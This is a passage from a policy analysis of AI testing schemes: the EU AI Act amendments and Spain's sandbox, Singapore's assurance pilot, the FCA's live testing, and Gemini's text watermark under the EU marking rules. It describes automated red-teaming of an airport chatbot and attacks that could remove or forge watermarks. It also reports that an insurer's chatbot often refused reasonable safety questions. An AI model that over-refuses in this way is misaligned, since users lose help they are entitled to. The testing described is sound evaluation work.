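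The amending law also clarifies a grace period for products already on sale. In general, a developer that puts a high-risk system on the market before the requirements start can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company with a finished recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027, when the requirements for such tools start. Testing it under Article 60 instead would require an approved plan and the consent of the people involved. This makes the Act's testing schemes less attractive during the period when regulators could learn most from them.

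Some of the requirements changed as well as the dates:

- The amending law moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Participants in that sector prepared for duties that will now reach them through a different law.
- All small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a simplified quality management system, an option that the Act had limited to the very smallest. Smaller participants may have prepared for more than they will need.
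- The Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. It must publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2, 2027, three months before the Annex III requirements start.

The delay makes the guides more useful in one respect, because companies have more time to use them and still lack most of the official alternatives. AESIA planned to revise the guides once the amending law had passed. They could also influence the European standards, as the Spanish government hoped when it opened the call.

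The sandbox could also have provided evidence for the amending law itself. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the Act's larger purpose is to create a permanent system for learning from experiments, which people miss if they ask only which rules a sandbox relaxes. One of the Act's stated aims for sandboxes is "evidence-based regulatory learning", and authorities' reports should recommend changes to the Act where relevant. Such evidence would have been valuable in 2026, when legislators were debating whether the requirements cost too much. But the Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025, a month before the guides came out, and the European Parliament adopted its position four days after the sandbox closed. Spanish officials worked closely with the Commission and may have shared what they learned earlier. Legislators cited consultations and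 other data on the burden of compliance, and the published Spanish material did not include the cost of any individual requirement.

### Who would join, and who can run one

Before the Spanish call opened, several start-ups told Sifted they were worried about the work involved. The head of Shakers, a recruitment company that had applied, said financial support would let it hire someone to handle the paperwork. The co-founder of TalentFY, which scores job candidates, said his eight-person company had no lawyers. Spain's technology lobby group, Adigital, suggested a subsidy and a badge of quality for companies that complied. Artigas refused to pay participants, arguing that subsidies would be discriminatory and that a company that couldn't spare the people and time shouldn't take part.

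These 2023 predictions show what might discourage applicants, not what the sandbox cost them. The 44 applications for 12 places suggest that enough companies still thought it worthwhile. The ministry counted 18 small or medium-sized companies and six start-ups among the applicants.

Ahern expects demand to be weaker among large companies. Lawyers who advise on the Act told her that well-resourced companies may prefer to rely on legal advice and their own testing, because a sandbox could duplicate that work. Companies may also be reluctant to show trade secrets to an authority that deals with their competitors, or to reveal how far they are from complying. Spain promised participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets. This probably helped recruit them, but it also limits how much other companies can learn from participants' mistakes.

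Running a sandbox is expensive for the authority too. Spain had 40 advisers for 12 systems, more than three per system, although they also prepared training material for other companies. Ahern argues that sandboxes help "the chosen few", while advice services can reach many more small companies, often sooner. She approves of Spain publishing the guides because this spreads the benefits beyond the participants. On the available evidence, the guides best justify the programme's cost.

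A bill that Spain's government approved on May 26, 2026 would let the authorities that enforce the Act in a particular sector create additional sandboxes. The bodies that make policy in that sector and those that protect fundamental rights there would have to take part. The Ministry for Digital Transformation said that AESIA would open new calls under the bill. The amending law also lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for certain systems built on general-purpose models.

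Most other countries had made much less progress when Ahern surveyed them in June 2025:

| Stage of preparation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Actively carrying out plans | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Declared intentions | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | 16 countries, including France, Germany and Italy |

Greece doesn't appear in any of Ahern's groups, and some countries have probably progressed since. Her main worry is that national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently, which would let developers choose the most lenient one. The sandboxes could also give advice that later conflicts with the European standards. Czechia has reduced that risk by asking its standards agency to set up its sandbox.

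The Act originally required every country to have a sandbox by August 2, 2026, and the amending law extended the deadline by a year. A country that opened one on the last permitted day and ran it for as long as Spain did would finish in October 2028, after the requirements had started to apply to both groups of high-risk systems. Participants would therefore have to comply with the requirements while still learning how to do so in the sandbox.

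## Singapore's assurance pilot and the UK's live testing of AI in finance

Singapore and the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, have tried out ways of testing AI applications with no AI-specific requirement in view, whereas companies in the Spanish sandbox were preparing for legal requirements. In Singapore, specialist firms tested 17 applications in early 2025, and the government used the lessons to write a voluntary guide called the Starter Kit. The FCA began working with financial firms in October 2025 on AI systems they use in live markets, and it plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. The Singapore pilot showed that an outside firm can test a deployed application within a few weeks. It provides much less evidence that such tests catch important faults, because the results are confidential.

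### Testing applications as well as models

Most safety tests examine foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build products on. A company building a customer service chatbot adds its own documents, instructions and filters, and any of these can cause errors. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, most safety benchmarks don't reflect how people use the finished product. One benchmark, for example, asks the model multiple-choice questions, which real users don't do.

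Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at a summit in Paris in February 2025. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the pilot's purposes as shaping standards for testing, building a market for outside testers and informing AI governance frameworks. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Each application had to use at least one large language model or similar model, and had to be in use or about to be. The tester had to be a firm that had neither built nor deployed the application. The tests had to be technical, so checking the deployer's paperwork did not count.

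The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot lists 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in a trial version or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

Testing took place in March and April 2025. Most of the applications were in use, but the testing was not live because the testers could not use data from live operation. They mostly worked with invented or historical cases instead, often on a copy of the system.

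### A bank's email drafts

Standard Chartered has a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients by combining a client's data and investment preferences with the bank's view of the markets. A relationship manager reviews the draft. The accounting firm PwC tested the tool, and the two companies describe the work in the AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025).

The bank and PwC focused on the risks that a draft would break the bank's internal rules or damage clients' trust. They started with 20 invented client profiles and two drafts for each, then created more, including unusual cases. The case study does not give the final number.

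PwC measured accuracy by having a second language model, called a judge, compare each draft with the data behind it and look for contradictions and hallucinations. To test compliance, PwC turned the tool's standing instructions into a checklist, and the judge checked each draft against every item. One item concerned promissory language, such as telling a client that an investment will rise.

The checklist was a clever way to turn a company's own policy into a test, but it measures only whether the tool follows its instructions. If the bank had forgotten to forbid something, the checklist would have left it out too.

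PwC also had the tool write several emails for the same client and measured how similar they were, on a scale from -1 to 1. This measures consistency, so a tool that made the same mistake every time could still get a perfect score. Two emails that differed only in saying "may rise" or "will rise" would also score as nearly identical, though "will rise" breaks the bank's rules. The compliance checklist would have to catch that difference.

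Human experts scored some of the drafts on the same measures so that PwC could compare their scores with the judge's. The case study doesn't report how many drafts they read or how often they agreed with the judge, so an outsider can't tell how far to trust the automated scores. PwC also had trouble getting enough of the experts' time.

The findings about the tool are confidential, but the case study reports that the work took about 100 hours of the bank's time and 520 hours of PwC's, and that running the models cost a few hundred dollars. Both organisations also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before testing could start.

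### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about things such as check-in, transit and shops. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested the chatbot for different faults.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or money). Its software wrote hostile prompts and adjusted them based on the replies, sending about 27,000 to a copy of the live system. A language model scored each reply from -2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

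PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply. This measure is useful for a public chatbot because an attacker who has to work for hours is less of a problem than one who succeeds at the first attempt. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with plain language models. This comparison is only a rough guide because AskMax also has filters and a fixed set of documents, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. The hospitals that tried the FAMOS dashboard had no agreed threshold either.

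Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested the chatbot under ordinary use. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic the chatbot covers, and three automated judges checked for hallucinations, offensive language and over-refusal (declining a question the chatbot could have answered). Measuring over-refusal alongside hallucination is sensible because a chatbot can avoid every false answer by refusing every question.

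The hallucination judge split each reply into separate claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. If those documents still listed a lounge that had closed, the judge would accept a wrong answer about it. Guardrails AI revised the judges three or four times until their verdicts matched what the airport wanted. People then checked a sample from every topic.

The case study describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust. By the rule of three, even if none of the 100 contained a hallucination, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. So 100 conversations are enough to find common faults, but a busy airport would also care about rarer ones.

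In a guest article in the foundation's report, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin writes that catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. It actually takes about 92,000, if the prompts are independent. With 10,000, the chance of seeing the failure even once is only 63%. The report was meant to spread good practice, and a company that followed this advice would greatly overestimate its test's chance of catching the failure.

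The airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the hostile testing, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems. PRISM Eval planned two tests with a round of improvements between them. Comparing the two tests could have shown whether testing made the chatbot safer, but the case study gives no results from either.

### When one language model marks another

Thirteen or 14 of the 17 projects used a language model as a judge (the foundation's report gives both figures). Testers can't read thousands of replies, so they need some automation, but a judge's mistakes can badly distort the result when the fault being tested for is rare.

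Suppose a chatbot hallucinates in 1% of its replies, and the judge catches 90% of hallucinations but wrongly flags 2% of good replies. In 1,000 replies, the judge will flag nine of the ten hallucinations and about 20 good replies. The measured hallucination rate will be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

If the testers know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct for it:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

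Here the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. But the correction depends heavily on the human check. If experts had reviewed only 50 good replies and found one that the judge had wrongly flagged, they would estimate the false positive rate at 2%, but the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 6%. The number of human checks is therefore as important as the number of automated ones, and the Standard Chartered and airport case studies don't say how many human checks were done.

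The firm Verify AI addressed this problem most directly when it tested an insurer's public chatbot for road safety advice. It sent the chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 on related matters that its source document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile ones. The firm could see only the final answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) concludes that language models can be used as judges but are unreliable without extra safeguards, so the firm used statistical methods to check them against human reviewers. It also found that the chatbot hallucinated frequently and often refused reasonable questions about safety. This is one of the few published findings about how well an application worked, though no rate is given.

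Changi General Hospital used ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check the output of a tool that summarises reports from bowel examinations and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe had the tool list eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, in a fixed format. The code then compared these facts and the final recommendation with experts' answers for about 100 past reports. It also applied the guidelines to the facts to see what the recommendation should have been.

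Sometimes the tool got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, which can happen when a patient meets several of the guidelines' criteria at once. For example, miscounting polyps may not change the advice for a patient who has both many polyps and a large one, but the same mistake could lead to the wrong advice for another patient. Testing only the recommendations would have missed the miscount in the first case. This is the pilot's best argument for checking the steps inside an application as well as its output.

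The method took about 30 hours in total, but it suits only tasks with clear right answers, which experts had to supply. The hospital's team and SoftServe also thought 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones.

### What the pilot published

The case studies are informative about method and effort:

| Application | Test material | Judge | Deployer's hours | Tester's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
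| Standard Chartered's emails | 20 client profiles, plus an unstated number | Language model, with some human checks | 100 | 520 |
| AskMax, hostile testing | About 27,000 prompts | Language model | 50, plus a developer's week | 50 |
| Insurer's road safety chatbot | 160,000 questions | Language model, checked by people | 8 | 38 |
| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant | 400 case summaries and 300 questions | Mostly rules, with a language model to extract facts | 30 | 120 |
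| UOB bank's internal chatbot | Questions about 10 public documents | Rules, a language model and experts | 80 | 520 |

The number of tests has little to do with how much work testing takes. Verify AI sent 160,000 questions with 38 hours of work, while PwC spent 520 hours on a much smaller set. PwC spent most of that time turning the bank's requirements into tests, which somebody would have to do again for each new application. Thirteen of the 17 teams said suitable test data was hard to find. According to the foundation, many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took several hundred hours.

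The foundation and IMDA chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. As a result, the foundation's report contains no failure rate for any of the 17 applications, and readers can't tell how many had serious faults or how many deployers fixed the faults that testers found. The MHRA, by contrast, published companies' results from the AI Airlock.

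The case studies also don't record who paid the testers or what they charged. A tester hoping for more work from a client has a reason to be lenient, and one giving a free demonstration has a reason to choose tests that show off its product. Deployers also had a lot of influence, because they named the risks that mattered to them and supplied most of the background material. At least 15 of the 17 prioritized inaccurate or unreliable output, but only about five prioritized unfair bias. Those priorities are reasonable for a company buying a productivity tool, but the people the tool assesses might well choose different ones.

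A deployer's assumptions can narrow a test, as they did at UOB. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the bank and PwC did not test for bias, partly because staff review every answer before using it. This assumes that staff will notice bias, which the testers did not check. The bank also kept its real prompts confidential, so PwC could measure only a proxy for the tool's actual performance.

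The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants later asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. The pilot could have checked whether testers agreed by giving two firms the same application and instructions. The airport had two testers, but they looked at different risks. If two competent firms disagreed widely about the same chatbot, a rule requiring outside tests would be premature.

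### The Starter Kit

IMDA drafted the Starter Kit from the pilot, industry workshops and advice from two government agencies. It published the draft in late May 2025, together with the pilot's findings, and took comments until June 25. The draft began with seven baseline tests, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, followed in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had given feedback. It is still voluntary and covers four risks:

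| Risk | What can go wrong | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The application states something false or unsupported | The insurer's road safety chatbot |
| Undesirable content | It produces harmful or offensive text | AskMax |
| Data disclosure | It reveals confidential information | A tester tried to extract trade secrets from a manufacturer's chatbot |
| Adversarial prompts | A user gets round its limits with hostile instructions | Attacks meant to make a scam checker label fraudulent messages as genuine |

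The kit combines written advice with tests that companies can run in Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source software. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a risk and the number of prompts, and the software grades the application from A to E. Some tests use a language model as a judge.

A grade gives companies the clear verdict that the airport lacked, but it may make them overconfident. If a company ran 50 prompts meant to extract personal data and none succeeded, the true success rate of such prompts could still be nearly 6%. The prompts are also general, whereas the pilot's testers usually had to write their own. IMDA acknowledges in the kit that developers need more benchmarks for particular contexts.

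One of the most common concerns in the pilot was that AI would break rules specific to an industry or organisation. This isn't among the four risks the kit covers, and a general kit could hardly cover every industry's rules. The foundation tells participants in its continuing scheme to consider these rules, but each company or its regulator has to turn them into tests.

That scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on July 7, 2025. Like the pilot, it matches deployers with testers, but companies can join at any time, and it also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Later entries include a job-matching tool and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children. The AI Verify Foundation says that taking part does not bring approval from IMDA or any other regulator.

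The sandbox could still lead to binding rules indirectly. Sector regulators can use it to try out their own testing frameworks, according to Human Resources Online, and IMDA expects the results to inform policy and a system for accrediting testers. A health regulator, for example, could start with SoftServe's method and decide what error rate is acceptable for a medical summary, though the pilot's confidential results would not help it much in doing so.

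### The FCA's tests in live markets

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 because financial firms were building AI systems and then not using them. Many firms confirmed that their trials had shown technical promise but stalled, partly because they were unsure what the regulator would accept. Unlike the FCA's 2016 sandbox for new financial products, the scheme focuses on how to check and monitor AI systems in use. It offers firms advice from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that sells AI testing.

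The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) describes 67 responses, only 15 of them from firms the FCA regulates. The other 52 came from groups such as technology companies, consultancies, universities and trade associations. Many of these sell AI or services for checking it, so the general enthusiasm for the scheme is weak evidence that banks needed it. One respondent, Advai, had also been a tester in the Singapore pilot.

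The most useful responses described what firms didn't know. Some respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough for a given use or should be 95%, and whether an AI system must outperform the staff it replaces or only match them. Others warned that a model may behave differently with real customers or become less accurate as the data change. Firms that buy a model from a supplier may be unable to find out its known biases or margins of error.

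Some respondents wanted firms to track outcomes, such as who gets accepted or refused, as well as the model's performance. A lending model might keep predicting defaults equally well while the share of older applicants it refuses doubles, because the mix of applicants has changed. Monitoring only accuracy would not detect this.

The FCA began work with its first group in October 2025 and the second in April 2026:

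| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, among others | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS |
| Applications closed | September 15, 2025 | March 24, 2026 |

The second group's projects include support for people choosing investments, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents and money-laundering detection, according to the FCA (2026). Several participants are large banks, so a monitoring method that works for them may be too expensive for a small lender.

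Neither that announcement nor the scheme's main page, the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), gives the number of customers involved, the measures firms are monitoring or the results that would make a firm stop. The number of customers will affect how much the tests can show. If a bank tried an investment tool on 2,000 customers and none received harmful guidance, the true rate could still be 0.15%, or 7,500 people among five million customers.

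The FCA expects testing to end by the close of 2026 and plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to judge whether monitoring found problems before customers complained, or whether tests before launch predicted what happened afterwards. The TORTUS trial in the AI Airlock showed that early tests do not always predict later results. The FCA could learn how common such gaps are by publishing results from before and after launch side by side, with firms' names removed if necessary. It has also promised to publish a report on good and poor practice for all financial firms later in 2026.

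### Whether to stop at guidance

The FCA has told the Prime Minister that it will avoid extra regulations for AI and rely on existing frameworks. This reflects a common principle among financial regulators. Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, explain that financial rules in OECD countries generally apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank is therefore responsible for unsuitable advice to a customer whether it comes from an employee or a chatbot. On this view, regulators mostly need to work out how to apply and enforce the rules they have.

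The Singapore pilot adds a practical argument against detailed rules, because testing methods are changing quickly. PRISM Eval changed its software during the airport test, so the team had to rewrite its scripts. A law specifying the original method would have been out of date within weeks. Participants also had no agreed pass mark that a law could adopt. IMDA can revise a voluntary kit in stages, whereas the EU had to amend its AI Act partly because the technical standards were late.

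The case for AI-specific expectations is that existing rules give firms too little guidance. Respondents told the FCA it was unclear how financial rules apply to designing, validating and monitoring AI models, especially for credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior managers are personally accountable and are expected to take "reasonable steps" to prevent failures. Some respondents said managers hesitate to approve AI systems because they don't know which steps would count as reasonable.

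Most of these firms wanted clarity, which guidance can provide, not necessarily new legal duties. Some went further and proposed that firms send anonymised performance data to an incident database monitored by the FCA. Others wanted stricter expectations for systems that make important decisions with little human involvement. AIUC, which insures AI systems, has urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body, to encourage firms to document assurance for each high-risk use. AIUC has an interest in this because documented tests would help it price its policies.

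A stronger argument for a duty is that guidance reaches mainly the firms that want it. The companies in both pilots volunteered, and a firm that suspects its chatbot is giving bad advice has little reason to invite an outside tester. Existing rules would still make the firm liable for harm, but customers may not realise the advice was bad, and the regulator may not hear about it for years. This is a smaller problem in finance, because the FCA already supervises firms and can investigate them. A job-matching website offered a voluntary kit may have no comparable supervisor.

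A law could require firms to test high-risk applications, keep the results and show them to the regulator on request, while leaving the methods to guidance. The Singapore pilot gives some support for this, since many teams completed a test in under 100 hours. It also shows a likely weakness, which is that a firm could meet the duty with 50 easy prompts. The regulator would need to set minimum sizes for the test and for the human check on any automated judge, and see enough results to know whether those minimums were reasonable.

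## Text watermarking in Gemini and the duty to mark AI output

Google DeepMind ran a more tightly controlled test on live users than the regulators' pilots described so far. It randomly sent each Gemini chatbot query to one of two versions, only one of which hid a statistical mark in its text, and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The ratings were almost identical. The EU now requires developers to mark AI output, and Anthropic, a competitor, uses a version of Google's method to meet that requirement for text. But the law is about whether other people can detect the mark, which DeepMind tested only in the laboratory.

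### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Readers will rarely mind which word is used. A watermark uses a secret key to make many small choices like this one, and anyone with the key can later check whether the choices fit it.

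Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*, describe how DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, does this:

1. The software combines the key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed, a number that determines the "random" values used in the next step.
2. It uses the seed to give every candidate token a value of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, these values look like coin tosses.
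3. It draws two tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random.
4. It repeats the contest in further rounds, like a knockout tournament, with new values each time. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds.

Averaged over all possible seeds, this doesn't change how often the model uses a word. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Both draws will be "overcast" 36% of the time. They will differ 48% of the time, and "overcast" will win half of those contests, adding 24%. The total is still 60%.

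To test a text, the detector works out the values again from the key and averages them:

Score = (1/mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) is the value of token xₜ in round ℓ, given the seed rₜ. The detector doesn't need the language model, so checking text takes little compute. Ordinary text should score about 50%, because about half of its token values will be 1 by chance, and marked text should score higher.

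A simplified watermark with one round shows why watermarks are hard to detect in short or predictable text. If two tokens are equally likely at every step, the two draws will be the same half the time, and the key will then have no effect on which token is chosen. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen tokens will have a value of 1. If one token is 99% likely, only 50.5% will. The table assumes a detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of ordinary texts.

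| Marked text | Expected score | Chance that the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, two equally likely choices each time | 62.5% | 12% |
| 400 tokens, two equally likely choices each time | 62.5% | over 99% |
| 400 tokens, one choice 99% likely each time | 50.5% | under 2% |

Using 30 rounds extracts more evidence from each token, so the real method needs less text than this. It still can't mark text where the model has no choice of next word. For example, only one word is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and much computer code is similarly constrained. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. A watermark that works well on a small model may therefore be harder to detect in text from a newer one.

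### Twenty million rated or unrated responses

In the live experiment, DeepMind sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could give any response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among the ratings, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals, so chance could easily explain them.

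Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, unlike the Airlock's comparison of two hospitals with different staff and hours. The precision of the result depends on the number of ratings, which the article doesn't give, and most chatbot users probably don't rate answers. If one response in 100 was rated and 70% of ratings were positive, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 0.4 percentage points, but it would still have ruled out a large loss of quality.

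Ratings of single answers also can't show whether answers have become more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the configuration they chose somewhat reduces variety among responses to the same prompt. A user who asks a question once would not notice this, but a teacher who reads 30 essays on the same subject might.

DeepMind supported the live result with a smaller test that other researchers can check, using Gemma 7B-IT, a small model that Google has released openly. Raters compared the model's answers to 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed the model by 0.57%. Google then adopted the watermark in the Gemini chatbot.

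The detection tests were much further from ordinary use. DeepMind ran them on three small open models, using questions that call for a several-sentence explanation, and compared the results with human answers to similar questions. The published results don't show how often the detector would find the watermark in a Gemini email that someone had shortened and pasted into a longer document.

The mark also did not cover everything Gemini wrote. Outside researchers reported in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) that their test found the pattern in text from the open version of SynthID-Text, but not in text from the interface other companies use to build on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This was consistent with DeepMind's statement that it was marking text from the Gemini website and app. At that time, a company could therefore have built a chatbot on Gemini that produced unmarked text.

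### The EU's duty to mark text and California's duty to mark media

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

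Legislators have postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, but the marking duty is in force. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and developers of older ones had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026).

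The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details. Six independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission confirmed in July that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to prove that their own methods are good enough. By November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the developers' section, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

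Signatories must normally mark images, audio and video with both signed information in the file and an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry file information, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Signatories must also provide a free detector. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because its results can be misleading.

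California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on August 2, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They must embed a hidden disclosure in AI content, give users the option of a visible one and offer a public detection tool. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review notes. Large platforms will have to let users inspect this information from January 1, 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders will have duties from 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. That source gives the act's starting date as August 1, 2026.

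DeepMind's text experiment therefore has no direct bearing on what California requires. Californians will still read marked text, because Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region.

### Little sign of the trial in the rules

The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the EU had settled the wording of Article 50 before DeepMind published its results that October. The trial could still have influenced the code, which the experts began drafting about a year later, but there is little evidence that it did. The code's commitments do not mention any product or trial. The European Commission says the drafters considered consultation responses and expert studies commissioned by the AI Office, but does not mention any company's experiment.

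The drafters changed their minds about watermarking text. An earlier draft treated text watermarks as unreliable and let developers keep logs or digital fingerprints of their output instead, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version requires the watermark and makes logging optional, and the law firm Freshfields lists the 200-token threshold among the additions. DeepMind's paper can't fully explain the change, because it was already available when the drafters wrote the earlier draft.

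Discussions with companies probably mattered more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told the news site Euractiv that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major developers. Google may have been one of them. Critics had argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words, and she replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Dathathri and colleagues are cautious about short texts for a different reason, because the detector has too little evidence. They did test some texts of exactly 200 tokens, but that is too common a round number to show where the threshold came from.

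Bontcheva and two other drafters also said publicly that California's law had been "instrumental" in defining and negotiating the rules on marking and detection. That law doesn't cover text, so it can't explain the 200-token rule either.

The trial has had a much clearer influence on how companies comply. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the AI Act. As evidence that readers wouldn't notice a difference, it cited DeepMind's live trial and its own internal tests, for which it gave no figures. The trial is good evidence about the general method, but it tested DeepMind's version on Gemini, not Anthropic's version on Claude.

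### Four requirements and one missing measurement

The code spells out the four qualities that Article 50 requires. DeepMind's published work covers them unevenly:

| Requirement | What it means in the code | What DeepMind had tested |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | Nothing comparable |
| Reliable | Low error rates across texts of different lengths and subjects | Detection on three small open models |
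| Robust | The mark survives ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | Laboratory tests with edits and paraphrasing |
| Interoperable | Detection works across companies, with a first solution due by February 2, 2027 | Nothing comparable |

The live experiment measured the quality of the text. Legislators can use the result to answer the complaint that compliance would make products worse. But the experiment provides no evidence that the rule will help people recognise AI text, which is the rule's purpose.

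DeepMind could have tested that with a modest addition. It could have asked a few thousand volunteers to write a letter or report, half of them using Gemini, and to finish it as they normally would. Running the detector on the finished documents would have given its miss rate and false positive rate in realistic use.

The code leaves such tests to each signatory, which must test its marks before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. Signatories may run these tests in a regulatory sandbox. The code sets no numerical limits for errors, and companies will use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The FDA had trouble comparing software makers that measured quality in different ways, and European regulators may have the same trouble with watermarks.

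The lack of a limit on false positives matters most when a detector's result could harm someone. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which contain marked text. A detector that finds 90% of these and has a 1% false positive rate will correctly flag 450 essays and wrongly flag 95, so about one accusation in six would be false. A false positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the false accusations to about one, but the detector would also miss more marked essays, especially short ones.

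DeepMind reported detection rates at a 1% false positive rate and mostly used a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. *TextSeal* (2026), which tested SynthID-Text against a newer watermark, used a statistical test instead of the Bayesian detector because a false positive in legal use can amount to a wrongful accusation. A regulator should therefore not expect DeepMind's published detection rates from a detector suitable for disciplinary or legal cases.

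Even a correct detection doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, according to Anthropic. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, so the detector would give the same result for a paper that a scientist wrote in Polish and had Claude translate as for one that Claude wrote in English. Human writing may also trigger a detection when Claude has only proofread or formatted it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), though Anthropic expects that light corrections will often leave too little of a mark to detect.

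### Edits, a shared method and open models

Critics doubt that watermarks will last. Dathathri and colleagues concede that edits and paraphrasing weaken them, and that attackers may be able to remove or forge them. A forged mark could make a person's own writing look AI-generated. Anthropic replies that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, and that a text with every word replaced is arguably no longer AI-generated.

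This answer is fair for a student who polishes a draft but weak for disinformation, because a false story does the same harm when reworded. The watermark will mostly identify text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. That could still help a search engine or publisher sort large amounts of ordinary text, but relying on it against an organised campaign would be unwise.

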